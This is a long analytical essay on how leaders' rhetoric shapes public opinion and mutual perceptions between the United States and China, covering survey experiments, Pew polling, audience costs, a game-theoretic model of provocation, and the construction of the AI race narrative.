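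Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested how much it matters who delivers a message. In 2012 they asked about 2,000 Americans nine foreign policy questions. Some people read only a neutral description of the issue. The rest also read a recommendation, which the researchers attributed at random to experts, Democratic experts or Republican experts without changing its content.

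On the two questions about China, experts advised against retaliating over its alleged currency manipulation and supported shifting American naval forces towards it. A third question, about tradable permits for greenhouse gases (cap and trade), is a useful comparison because the parties were already far apart on it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share agreeing with the experts, compared with people who read no expert opinion. Most of the changes of six points or less could be due to chance.

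| Issue and respondents | Experts, no party named | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese currency, Democrats | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| Chinese currency, Republicans | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Naval shift, Democrats | +7 | +9 | −1 |
| Naval shift, Republicans | +9 | −6 | +5 |
| Cap and trade, Democrats | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| Cap and trade, Republicans | 0 | 0 | +11 |

On the currency question, the speaker's party made little difference. Without expert advice, 68 per cent of Republicans wanted tariffs on China, and hearing that Democratic experts opposed them cut that share by 24 points. On cap and trade, only the Republican label had any effect, and it made Democrats less likely to support a policy that most of them favoured. So, contrary to common belief, people do listen to the other party on many issues, though not on those the parties already fight over.

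The currency result is old, though. Guisinger (2021), in *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, points out that trade has since become far more partisan among politicians and voters. If someone ran the experiment again today, the answers on Chinese tariffs would probably look more like those on cap and trade.

People are not always swayed by expert messages, even on distant issues. Guisinger and Saunders also asked about military intervention in Syria, and repeated the question in August 2013, when American airstrikes looked imminent. The expert messages had almost no effect. Guisinger and Saunders suspect that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left voters in both parties with firm views on the subject.

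Some political scientists think this approach gives leaders too much credit. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff's argument that the public has principles even if it lacks information. If people could only repeat what politicians told them, they would not disagree with politicians as often as they do. PoliSciData's *Elite vs Peer Influence in Foreign Policy Opinions* summarises five experiments in which other ordinary people influenced foreign policy views at least as strongly as leaders did. Leaders may still account for some of that influence indirectly, since a neighbour may have got an opinion from a speech.

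### Does a threat from China unite Americans?

American commentators sometimes hope that a threat from China would unite Democrats and Republicans, as they believe the Soviet threat did. Rachel Myrick (2021) tested this idea on 2,500 American adults in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* Some read nothing about China. Others read a short report, adapted from a real intelligence assessment, that said China was expanding its military influence, was spying on Americans and could disrupt the power grid. Half of those who read the report were told that nonpartisan experts had written it, and saw the cover of the assessment. The other half were told that it came from the Trump administration, and saw a picture of Trump.

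Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that China poses a threat to the United States. Compared with its size among people who had read nothing, the gap between the parties was about a third as large when the warning came from nonpartisan experts and twice as large when it came from Trump. Trump's name made Republicans more alarmed, while Democrats answered much as if they had never seen the report. Trump's name also roughly doubled the gap between the parties over whether using military force against China was acceptable, adding about nine points.

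Myrick tested whether a common enemy makes Americans dislike each other less. People who had read nothing rated their own party 53 points higher than the other party on a 100-point scale. Reading about China reduced that gap by one to three points, which could be chance. Her study of presidential approval ratings found that real security crises do narrow the gap between the parties, but only briefly.

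Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, adding a version of the warning from the Biden administration. This time, all the warnings increased support in both parties for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and limits on scientific exchange with China. Naming Trump or Biden made little difference. Again, no version reduced the dislike between the parties.

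The most likely reason for the difference is that people in both parties were more worried about China by 2023 than Myrick's respondents had been in 2019. Even a warning from a president they distrusted therefore matched what they already believed. Biden may also have had an advantage as a Democrat. Voters expect Democrats to be softer on foreign adversaries, so they may think a Democrat who warns about one has a good reason.

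These experiments suggest that hostile words about China influence supporters of both parties most easily when both groups are already hostile to China. Both were in 2023, when American views of China were at their lowest in Pew's series, but that may no longer be true.

Agreement among leaders also seems to matter for unity at home. In *Us And Them*, Schwartz and Tierney (2025) described the threat much more vividly than Myrick had, but still found that it did not reduce polarisation on its own. Polarisation fell only when readers also learned that Democratic and Republican leaders agreed about the threat. Such agreement is rare in Washington, so a politician who talks up the threat from China to unite the country will probably fail.

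### The "Chinese virus"

An experiment can show that words change answers in a survey, but it is harder to establish whether they change how people treat each other. The case researchers have studied most closely is a phrase Trump used early in the pandemic. On 16 March 2020 he wrote on Twitter about industries hurt by "the Chinese Virus", and he kept using the phrase for some time afterwards.

Yulin Hswen and colleagues (2021) analyzed tweets from the weeks around that date. About half of the hashtags that appeared with #chinesevirus expressed anti-Asian sentiment, compared with about a fifth of those with #covid19. This is weak evidence that the phrase caused the sentiment, because people who already disliked Asians would be the first to use it.

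*Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?* (2022), by Andy Cao, Jason Lindo and Jiee Zhong, found that anti-Asian incidents jumped after Donald Trump's first "Chinese virus" tweets in March 2020. The jump was much larger in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 than in those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Comparing these counties helps separate the effect of the tweets from that of fear of the virus. Fear spread everywhere that month, so if it alone had caused the incidents, they should have risen by similar amounts in both groups of counties.

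The weakness is that the counties also differed in which news channels people watched and how they reacted to lockdowns, which began in the same weeks as the tweets. The estimated extra rise in Trump-supporting counties, 4,000 per cent, is so large because hardly anyone had recorded an incident there before. Stop AAPI Hate, a website that collects reports of anti-Asian incidents, opened three days after the first tweet, so any count based on such reports would have risen even if behaviour had stayed the same. Nobody knows how many of the attackers had seen the tweets.

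Trump was not the only one using this language. Using results from an online test of unconscious bias, Sean Darling-Hammond and colleagues (2020) found that the tendency to see Asian Americans as less American, which had been falling for years, began to rise on 8 March. That was eight days before Trump's tweet and followed a surge of phrases like "Chinese virus" in conservative media. Over a longer period, CNN and Fox News both increasingly portrayed China as a threat, according to *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, an analysis of their transcripts from 2010 to 2020. Fox more often stressed threats to the United States, while CNN concentrated on threats to other countries and international institutions.

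On this evidence, Trump's phrase probably made matters worse, particularly among his supporters. It is impossible to say how much worse, because he was repeating something many of them were already hearing.

### Slogans about the nation

Nationalist framing in both countries relies on familiar phrases. In China the most important is "national rejuvenation". Xi adopted it on 29 November 2012, two weeks after becoming head of the Communist Party, when he visited a history exhibition in Beijing and called the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" its greatest dream in modern times.

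The word implies an earlier fall. Chinese schools teach that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century, from the First Opium War, which began in 1839, until the Communists took power in 1949. Much of this history is accurate, since Britain, Japan and others did seize territory and impose treaties by force. The Party made it a larger part of education after the 1989 protests. At the Party's centenary on 1 July 2021, Xi said that the Chinese people would never again let foreigners bully them, and that anyone who tried would bash their heads against a "great wall of steel".

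"America First" also predates Trump's use of it. It was the name of a committee that tried to keep the United States out of the Second World War in 1940 and 1941. Trump made it the theme of his inaugural address on 20 January 2017. The slogan doesn't refer to a rival, but Trump often named one. At a rally in May 2016 he had called China's trade surplus with the United States "the greatest theft in the history of the world". Democrats have a milder version. In April 2021 Biden told Congress that the United States was competing with China and other countries "to win the 21st century".

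American politicians now also describe China as an adversary in AI. On 25 June 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that in the AI contest "America is the superhero" and China the "supervillain". The South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), which is also on Republican senator Jim Banks's Senate website, quotes Banks calling the AI race "a moral race for our country" and China its "biggest adversary". Two days before Mast spoke, Bessent had said that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead.

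Mast's practical argument was that if Americans have a powerful model six days before China does, they can use it to find and repair holes in their own systems, but if China gets it six days earlier, it can exploit those holes. A listener could question this by asking how long the repairs take. The superhero comparison is harder to argue with because it makes the outcome a matter of good and evil. Someone who accepts it will find it difficult to discuss rules that might slow both countries.

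Mast and Banks spoke a month after Trump's visit to Beijing, so Republican voters were hearing senior members of their party describe China as a villain while their president said he got on well with its leader.

### Why Democrats warmed to China more than Republicans

American views of China have softened since 2023, and so has Trump's tone towards Xi. But Pew Research Center's figures by party don't fit well with the idea that people simply follow their leaders. If they did, Republicans' views would have softened most, and would have done so after the truce of October 2025.

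| Share of party supporters | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans favourable to China | 10% | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Democrats favourable to China | 18% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| Republicans who call China an enemy | 53% | 59% | 45% | 44% |
| Democrats who call China an enemy | 27% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Nearly all the change in Republican opinion came between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when Trump returned to office but was also raising tariffs on China. Over the following year, as he moved from a trade war to a truce, Republican opinion barely changed, while Democrats warmed toward China by another eight points.

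Since 2023, the share with a favourable view of China has risen by 16 points among Democrats and 8 among Republicans, but it has nearly doubled in both parties, so the contrast between them is smaller than the point gains suggest. Republicans started from such a low base that few of them were ready to change their minds. Still, if the president's tone were the main influence, a popular president with a loyal party should have raised the share among Republicans by more than two points in a year.

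According to Pew Research Center, 78 per cent of Republicans aged 50 and over are confident that Trump can make good decisions about China, compared with 64 per cent of younger Republicans. Yet older Republicans, like supporters of his "Make America Great Again" movement, take a harder line on China than the rest of the party. This does not fit the simple theory that people adopt the views of leaders they trust. Republican confidence in Trump's China policy fell by seven points between August 2025 and March 2026, so some of his supporters may have noticed his softer line and disliked it.

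Elite-cue theory can still explain this if it includes everyone who gives cues. Trump has praised Xi, but other senior Republicans, including Wicker, Banks and Mast, have kept attacking China, so Republican voters get no clear direction from their leaders. The large drop in 2024–25 is easier to explain. Under Biden, Republican politicians had a strong incentive to say that the president was letting China win. Once Trump was president, Republican voters may have felt safer, whatever he said about Xi.

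Until January 2025, Democrats also heard from a president they trusted that China was a serious competitor, and his administration was building its technology policy around that claim. Since then the loudest warnings about China have come from Republicans, and the experiments on partisan messages suggest that Democrats would discount them. Some Democrats may also have come to think better of China because they opposed Trump's tariffs on it. But if they were only reacting against Trump, his friendliness towards Xi after October 2025 should have turned them against China again, and it did not.

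Some likely causes have little to do with what anyone said about China. Anger over the pandemic has faded. China may also look better by comparison to Americans who dislike Trump's behaviour abroad. The Chicago Council's researchers partly suggest this when they point out that Democrats dislike a rivalry run by Trump. This second explanation fits the timing and the partisan pattern better than the idea that people copied their president, though nobody has tested it directly.

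Leaders can also follow the public. American opinion had begun to warm by March 2025, seven months before the truce, and tariffs were making voters worry about prices. A president who reads polls had a reason to make peace with Beijing even if his own view of China had not changed. If Trump was responding to public opinion, the warming that his softer tone appears to have caused was also partly a cause of that tone. An experiment could help separate the two effects by showing randomly chosen Americans one of Trump's warm remarks about Xi and comparing their answers with those of people who had not seen it. Because voters expect Republicans to be tough on China, praise from a Republican might persuade people in both parties, as Biden's warnings seem to have done in 2023.

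### Tough talk and backing down in China

Chinese experiments suggest that Xi is not free to say what he likes, even though he faces no election and no opposition party. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the support that leaders lose at home when they make a threat and then fail to carry it out. Li and Chen (2018) found something similar in survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, although these costs were long thought to belong mainly to democracies. Respondents disapproved strongly when their government made empty threats or broke commitments, because they worried about China's international reputation.

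Public reaction to an unfulfilled threat depends heavily on its wording. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using an invented scenario and the other reminding people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of the government's inaction when it had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats even when it did nothing.

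This gives Chinese officials a reason to use fierce but vague language. Promising "countermeasures" with no date or list of targets pleases the public without committing the government to any specific action. Foreign officials who know this can discount such statements, but they may then miss the occasional threat that Beijing intends to carry out.

Weiss and Dafoe also found that leaders can use nationalist language to justify restraint. Approval rose when the government said that holding back now would bring success later, and when it recalled the injustices that foreign powers had inflicted on China. The story of national humiliation can therefore be used to support restraint as well as conflict. A leader can tell people that China has suffered before, has grown stronger, and can wait.

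Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked more directly how a Chinese leader could get out of a crisis. In 2015 they gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which the government chose not to fight, and they varied the reason it gave. Approval rose when leaders:

- promised economic sanctions instead of force;
- said that China was by nature a peaceful country;
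- pointed to what a war would cost China's development;
- accepted mediation by the United Nations.

Backing down after an American military threat was the exception, and such a threat may make the public more hostile. The other results weaken the familiar claim that an angry public leaves Chinese leaders no choice. These leaders have several effective excuses for backing down, and two of them, China's peaceful identity and the needs of development, are already standard in official speeches.

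All of these experiments concern threats of force or territorial disputes, where Chinese people have strong feelings and a long history to draw on. Most people probably have weaker opinions about chip licences or AI safety rules. If Zaller is right, a Chinese leader should be even freer to compromise on AI than on territory, unless state media have already spent months telling people that the nation's survival depends on AI.

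Public opinion still limits leaders to some extent. In a separate article, Weiss used five surveys to show that Chinese attitudes on foreign policy are more hawkish than dovish, and that younger people may be more hawkish than their elders. Internet users and elites were even more inclined to favour military strength. Leaders who want to compromise have to deal with these opinions, even though the government's own schools and newspapers helped create them.

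### What censorship changes

Americans who hear the president attack China can also hear a senator, a business leader or a comedian disagree. Chinese censors remove most such disagreement. More people hear the official message and few hear a rival one, so they have less reason to resist it. China also has no opposition party whose supporters would reject a claim because Xi had made it. Chinese citizens can still distrust the government, but they have little help in working out what is wrong with a message.

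Censorship can work even when people have the means to get around it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free software to get around the blocks on foreign websites. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news. When the researchers also gave some students a temporary incentive to visit a foreign news site, many kept reading after it ended, and their views changed substantially. These were students at an elite university, and older or rural people might react differently.

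Chinese leaders can also play down an embarrassing dispute with another country or publicise it widely. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* (Chubb, 2023) examines why Beijing publicised the South China Sea arbitration, a case over its maritime claims that it lost in 2016. Possible reasons include rallying supporters, threatening foreigners, distracting the public from other problems and calming people down. Leaders also decide whether to allow protests against a foreign country. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) argues that such protests are risky for the government to allow and hard to suppress, so other states can learn something about its intentions from whether it permits or stifles them.

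Government control of information also affects audience costs. Every respondent in the experiments knew about the threat and the failure to act on it. In a real crisis, censors could delete reports of the failure, or a spokesman could announce a victory. An empty threat may therefore lose a Chinese leader less public support in practice than it does in a survey, although some foreign news gets past the censors and nationalist commentators online are quick to notice weakness.

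Censorship also makes the influence of official rhetoric hard to measure. An experiment compares people who have just read an official message with people who have not, but in China the second group has been hearing similar messages since primary school. One more message may change little, even if the messages together have shaped most of what both groups believe. American researchers have the same problem with any subject that has filled the news for years, but in China it applies to nearly everything the Party says about the United States.

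## How hostile words are read in the other capital

Foreign officials hear most of what a leader tells his own public. Around the start of the pandemic, some Chinese diplomats began using the media and social networks to insult their country's critics, and Western journalists named them "wolf warriors" after a series of Chinese action films. Camille Brugier argues in *“Wolf Warrior” Diplomacy* that the diplomats were really addressing people in China, whose support the Communist Party wanted to keep. But the insults also reached foreigners and strengthened the impression that China is a threat.

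American politicians also speak to two audiences. A line that pleases voters also reaches officials in Beijing, who have to decide whether it shows what the United States intends to do. They will prepare for attacks that nobody intends if they read every boast as a plan, but they may miss a real warning if they ignore what politicians say to voters.

### When words are credible

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker and doesn't bind him to anything. It can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two drivers on a narrow road signal who will go first. Rivals have less reason to believe each other. A government planning an attack will claim to want peace, and so will one that isn't, so the listener learns very little from the claim. Hostile talk is similarly hard to read, because a politician who wants a confrontation may use the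 same words as one who only wants votes.

A statement is more believable if making it would hurt someone who didn't mean it. James Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs, the support a leader loses at home by backing down, can have this effect. If a leader promises to close a strait on Friday unless the other side withdraws, everyone will know by Saturday whether he kept his word. A bluffer has good reason not to make that promise, so the rival has some reason to believe a leader who does. This works only if the threat is specific, the public would mind a retreat, and the rival knows that it would.

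In the Chinese experiments described earlier, only explicit threats created audience costs, so Americans should pay more attention to those than to vague ones. Leaders seem to know the risk and mostly avoid it. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found hardly any in which audience costs made much difference.

A government can also build a reputation for following through when it uses certain words. People's Daily told India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1978 not to say that China hadn't warned them, and China went to war with each within two months. In May 2019, during the trade war, the newspaper used the same phrase about rare earths, but China did not restrict exports of the metals themselves until 2025. The phrase becomes a little less useful as a warning each time China doesn't act on it.

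Most of what American and Chinese leaders say about AI is cheap talk in this sense. When Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", he threatened nobody and set no date, and he could abandon that position with few consequences.

### A model of provocation

Both countries have politicians and commentators who want a harder line than their leader does. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a 2012 economics article by Baliga and Sjöström, shows how such a person can make two reluctant governments hostile with only a public statement.

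In their model, the leaders of countries A and B each choose at the same moment whether to act in a hostile or a peaceful way. A hostile act might be an arms purchase, a troop movement or a tough position in negotiations. The table gives a leader's payoff, which depends on what the rival does:

| Leader's choice | Rival is hostile | Rival is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | −c | μ − c |
| Peaceful | −d | 0 |

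Here c is what a leader loses by being hostile, μ is the benefit of being hostile towards a peaceful rival, and d is the harm from staying peaceful when the rival is hostile. Each leader knows his own c but not the other's. If p is the chance that the rival will be hostile, a leader gains μ − c + (d − μ)p by choosing hostility over peace.

Suppose first that d is larger than μ, so that being caught off guard is worse than missing a chance to exploit the other side. Hostility then becomes more attractive as p rises. A leader whose c is below μ will always be hostile, and one whose c is above d will always be peaceful. Leaders in between want to match the rival. Some turn hostile because the rival might be a committed hawk, others because the rival might be a leader who turns hostile for that reason, and so on.

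Country A now also has a provocateur. Everyone knows that he wants A's leader to be hostile, though he would prefer B to be peaceful. He knows A's c, perhaps because he is a political insider, but not B's. He can speak publicly before the leaders choose.

The provocateur speaks only when A's leader is wavering, because a provocation won't change what A does if its leader is a firm hawk or a firm dove, and will only make B more dangerous. B's leader can work this out, and so concludes from a provocation that A is about to turn hostile. B therefore turns hostile too, unless its leader is a firm dove. A's leader expects this and becomes hostile out of fear, as B's leader predicted.

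Suppose, as an invented example, that c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, with μ = 2 and d = 6. With no provocateur, each leader is hostile one time in three. If A's leader has a c of 4, staying peaceful means a one-in-three chance of losing 6, an expected loss of 2. Hostility would mean an expected loss of about 2.7, so A stays peaceful. A provocation raises the chance that B is hostile to 60 per cent. The expected loss is now 3.6 from staying peaceful and 3.2 from hostility, so A's leader turns hostile and is worse off, with an expected loss of 3.2 instead of 2.

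Even the provocateur's silence does some harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not a waverer. Waverers would all have stayed peaceful if left alone, so ruling them out leaves a larger share of hawks among the possible leaders. In the example, B is hostile about 35 per cent of the time after silence, slightly more than the original 33. Overall, the chance that both countries stay peaceful falls from 44 to 36 per cent. Every kind of leader in both countries would be better off without the provocateur, including hawks who agree with him, because they too prefer a peaceful opponent.

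The leaders might try to ignore him, but neither can be sure the other will. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who doesn't answer a provocation may look weak at home. If B's leader gains enough popularity by hitting back, an agreement to ignore provocations will not hold.

When μ is larger than d, a hostile rival is a reason to back down, and the result reverses. This is closer to the deterrence model, in which weakness invites aggression. A message that frightened B would now also make A back down, which the provocateur doesn't want. He would always send whichever message made B more peaceful, so B would learn nothing from it and he would have no influence.

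A pacifist in country A does have influence in this case. He holds a peace rally when A's leader is a moderate who can still be scared off, and this reveals that A will back down. B becomes more hostile, and A's leader gives way to avoid a fight. If the two numbers in the example are swapped, the chance that B is hostile rises from 43 per cent when nobody speaks to 60 per cent after a rally. B gains and A loses, and the rally could raise or lower the chance of peace.

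Provocation is more dangerous if governments respond to hostility by retaliating than if they back down. China answered the American chip controls with restrictions of its own, which looks more like retaliation. Someone who thinks China would give up on advanced AI if it fell far enough behind expects it to back down, and so has less reason to worry about tough speeches.

Roger Wicker's attack on Xi during the airfield welcome in September looks a little like a provocation of this kind. If it was one, Chinese officials should have been mildly encouraged, since a provocateur has no need to act when his own president is already hostile. But Wicker may just have been saying what he thought. The model assumes that the provocateur knows his leader's mind, and few senators could claim to know Trump's. Baliga and Sjöström show that a provocateur without this knowledge may fail, making the rival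 leader hostile while his own stays peaceful.

They also point out that provocateurs have more power when foreigners can't distinguish their acts from the government's. Chinese officials can tell a senator from a president, but American readers of Global Times seldom know which articles the leadership wanted.

### How provocation affects public opinion

The idea that a leader may gain popularity by hitting back is only an assumption of the model. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for public pressure to retaliate in China, using two survey experiments and a comparison of opinion before and after American naval patrols. They found that people become more critical of their government if it fails to act after an incident they see as a provocation.

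*Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss, 2016) is an early account of research on how Chinese internet users respond to American military actions. The researchers reminded some users that the United States had flown B-52 bombers through an air zone China claims in the East China Sea, and had flown reconnaissance missions close to China, including one that led to the April 2001 collision that killed a Chinese pilot. Those who read the reminder disapproved more of their own government. The researchers were also running surveys when American warships sailed through disputed waters in the South China Sea on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016, and approval of the government dipped after each patrol.

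The comparison around the patrols is less reliable than the experiments, because other news could have moved opinion in the same weeks. Chinese state media also denounced the patrols as provocative, so Beijing may have caused part of the dips itself by complaining loudly and then doing nothing.

Reminders of national humiliation raise approval of the government instead. People can blame today's leaders for a bomber that flew past two years ago, but not for failing to stop the Opium War. A leader who wants to stir up patriotism without having to act on it would therefore do better to talk about nineteenth-century humiliations than about recent incidents.

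Americans react to provocation too. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang asked them about invented incidents between American and Chinese military aircraft, some of which killed an American pilot, and found strong evidence that provocation makes people want to stand firm. According to *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them*, a summary of the study by the anti-war group World BEYOND War, 1,761 people took part, in five groups, and one scenario was a weather accident. If people only wanted the pilot's death to have been worth something, the accident should have made them as determined to stand firm as a Chinese attack did. The researchers found some signs that honour, revenge and reputation explain the reaction.

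All these incidents involved ships or aircraft, and people died in some of them. An insulting sentence in an AI strategy would probably cause much less anger, and most people would hear about it only if their own politicians or newspapers brought it up.

### What changed the tone of China's Foreign Ministry

Spokespeople for China's foreign ministry answer journalists' questions several times a week, which gives researchers a long record of official language. Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, scored this record with a general dictionary of positive and negative words, then used a statistical test to find when the average tone shifted. The tone became clearly more negative in July 2019 and slightly milder after September 2022. It had hardened towards rich democracies once before, around 2000, the year after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy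 in Belgrade.

The spokespeople's choice of words also changed in the harsher period, when they were mostly hitting back at critics. They typically used terms meaning "responsibility for a crime", "discredit" and "ideology", and referred to Hong Kong. "Territory" and "core interests", which a government might use to announce new demands, were not typical of this period.

Lim and colleagues think Chinese diplomats' new tone came mainly from tighter Party control of the Foreign Ministry. In January 2019 Qi Yu, a senior official from the Party's personnel department, became the ministry's Party secretary, and Party discipline inspectors began to examine the ministry. These changes gave diplomats new reasons to sound loyal. If that is right, an American official who took the new tone as a sign of new aims abroad misread it, because the diplomats were mainly responding to pressure inside the ministry.

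The dates alone can't prove this, and the paper doesn't claim they do. When mass protests began in Hong Kong in June 2019, the trade war was at its height and the United States had just restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Any of these could have made a spokesman angrier. The later softening is harder to explain by American pressure, because it began just before the chip controls of October 2022 and continued after they were imposed.

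In an earlier analysis of twenty years of briefings, *Wolf Warriors and Diplomacy in the New Era*, Dai and Luqiu (2022) also found more hostile language under Xi, but only on particular issues. Lim and colleagues report that these included Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and that the earlier analysis dates the increase to 2018. The two papers measured hostility differently, so it isn't surprising that their dates for the increase differ by a year or so. Because the increase was limited to particular issues, harsh words about Hong Kong give foreign readers only weak evidence about China's plans in other areas, such as chip exports or AI.

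### Xi's charge of containment

Xi usually left it to others to criticise the United States by name. He made an exception on 6 March 2023, when he accused it of "containment, encirclement and suppression" in remarks to members of a national advisory body. He added that this treatment had created unprecedented difficulties for China's development.

Many of the advisers in the room came from private business and had reason to be unhappy. China's economy had grown by only 3 per cent in 2022, against a target of about 5.5 per cent, after long pandemic lockdowns and a crackdown on large technology companies. By blaming the Americans, Xi gave the advisers an explanation that did not involve his own decisions. But Xinhua published the remark, so he evidently did not mind a wider audience hearing it. The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned of conflict if the United States did not change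 course.

On 8 March Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that Xi's speech was his most direct public criticism of the United States so far. She thought it probably reflected pessimism in Beijing about relations with Washington, and worry about China's economy and technology. She also thought Xi wanted people in China and the surrounding region to blame the United States for any rise in tension. Yet her agencies still judged that China's leaders preferred a stable relationship.

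Haines read the speech carefully. She allowed for the domestic audience without treating the speech as empty, and she did not take a complaint about American policy as a threat of war. The speech revealed less about Chinese beliefs than the headlines suggested, since Wang Jisi had described the same suspicion among Chinese leaders in 2012. But Xi was now willing to voice it under his own name, which has consequences inside China because lower officials and state media tend to repeat the leader's phrases and can't easily contradict them.

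### How American statements on AI sound in China

The Trump administration wrote its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance", mainly for American companies and agencies. But the plan came out in July 2025, just as foreign experts were gathering in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. Samm Sacks, who researches Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was there. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant told one of the meetings that the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

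The complaint makes sense because an official in Beijing who proposes limits on AI has to answer colleagues who say that limits would help the Americans, and the American government had just made a statement those colleagues could quote in support. Some American advocates of regulation face the same objection about China.

Still, this is one unnamed person's remark, reported by an American who doubts that rivalry is the right way to think about AI and who was arguing in the same article that the race story does harm. The participant may also have found it convenient to blame Washington for a debate that was going badly for other reasons. China's official response doesn't show that the hardliners had won. At the same conference, days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. But his officials must have prepared the proposal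 before they saw the plan, so it is weak evidence of the plan's later effect. Better evidence would be an account of a particular Chinese safety proposal that failed because opponents cited the American wording.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, while Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge over China. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts' view that both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance in technology.

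Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a front-runner who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everyone else to slow down. He predicted no company would really slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's proposal also included tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories he accused of distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. A Chinese reader could fairly ask why a plan to make AI safer for everybody included measures to hold back one country. Amodei would presumably answer that American companies can't risk slowing down if a rival is about to catch up.

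The experts went too far when they treated Amodei and Johnson as partners, because one wanted the industry to slow down and the other did not. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about safety. The experts made the error Jervis described, of seeing a quarrel within the other country as part of a plan. If a reader counts both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as containment, hardly anything an American could say about AI would change that reader's mind.

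Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade studies institute, similarly accused the Americans of always assuming that others will treat them as they would treat others. Ma had just reasoned in much the same way about the American companies, explaining their motives by describing what anyone in the lead would want.

It is also unclear whom Global Times was writing for. The article is in English, so its likely readers are foreigners, and it may have been meant partly to persuade them that American safety warnings are insincere. The article doesn't prove that Xi's government believed this. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had been milder two days earlier. He criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" without naming the United States, and called for the open development of AI. Chinese officials were then preparing for the Washington summit, where Xi urged human control over AI.

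### The view that governments ignore speeches

Many scholars and officials think it is a mistake to pay so much attention to language. They argue that leaders can say things without acting on them and that intentions can change, so governments should watch what their rivals build and do. Much of the record supports them. In November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response to a new chip rule rather than a speech. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips have a problem whatever tone American officials take.

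A government's actions don't always show their purpose. The October 2022 chip controls could have been a narrow military measure or part of an effort to hold back China's whole economy. Jake Sullivan's speech about keeping the largest possible lead made the broader aim seem more plausible. Military uses of AI are particularly hard to judge from outside, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software running in it. This gives officials more reason to study a rival's statements.

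The objection is also wrong about how leaders assess their rivals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the United States under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan judged the Soviet Union. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, but leaders relied much more on their own theories and on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings.

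The effect of words alone is hard to measure because they usually come with actions. The AI Action Plan, for example, also called for stricter enforcement of export controls, so a Chinese official who took a harder line after reading it may have been responding to the policy rather than its wording. The effect of Trump's remark about brakes, the day after the September summit, is easier to isolate because he announced no new measure with it. Xi received him in Shenzhen eight weeks later, and the official Chinese account of that meeting was as warm as earlier ones.

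## How the story of an AI race with China was built

Trump could reject "brakes" on AI in a single sentence because his listeners already knew the story that the United States and China are racing for a decisive lead in AI and that one of them will win. Technology companies, defence officials, think tanks and worried researchers had spent about ten years spreading this story, and many of them wanted something from the government.

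### American reactions to China's 2017 plan

China's national AI plan of July 2017 gave Americans some grounds for concern. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the State Council wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI and to have an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. The State Council also admitted that China lagged behind, partly because it lacked high-end chips. Americans could read the plan as a bid for dominance or as an attempt to catch up.

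People with something to sell tended to read China's work on AI as a bid for dominance. Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the AI contest at least as important as the space race. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

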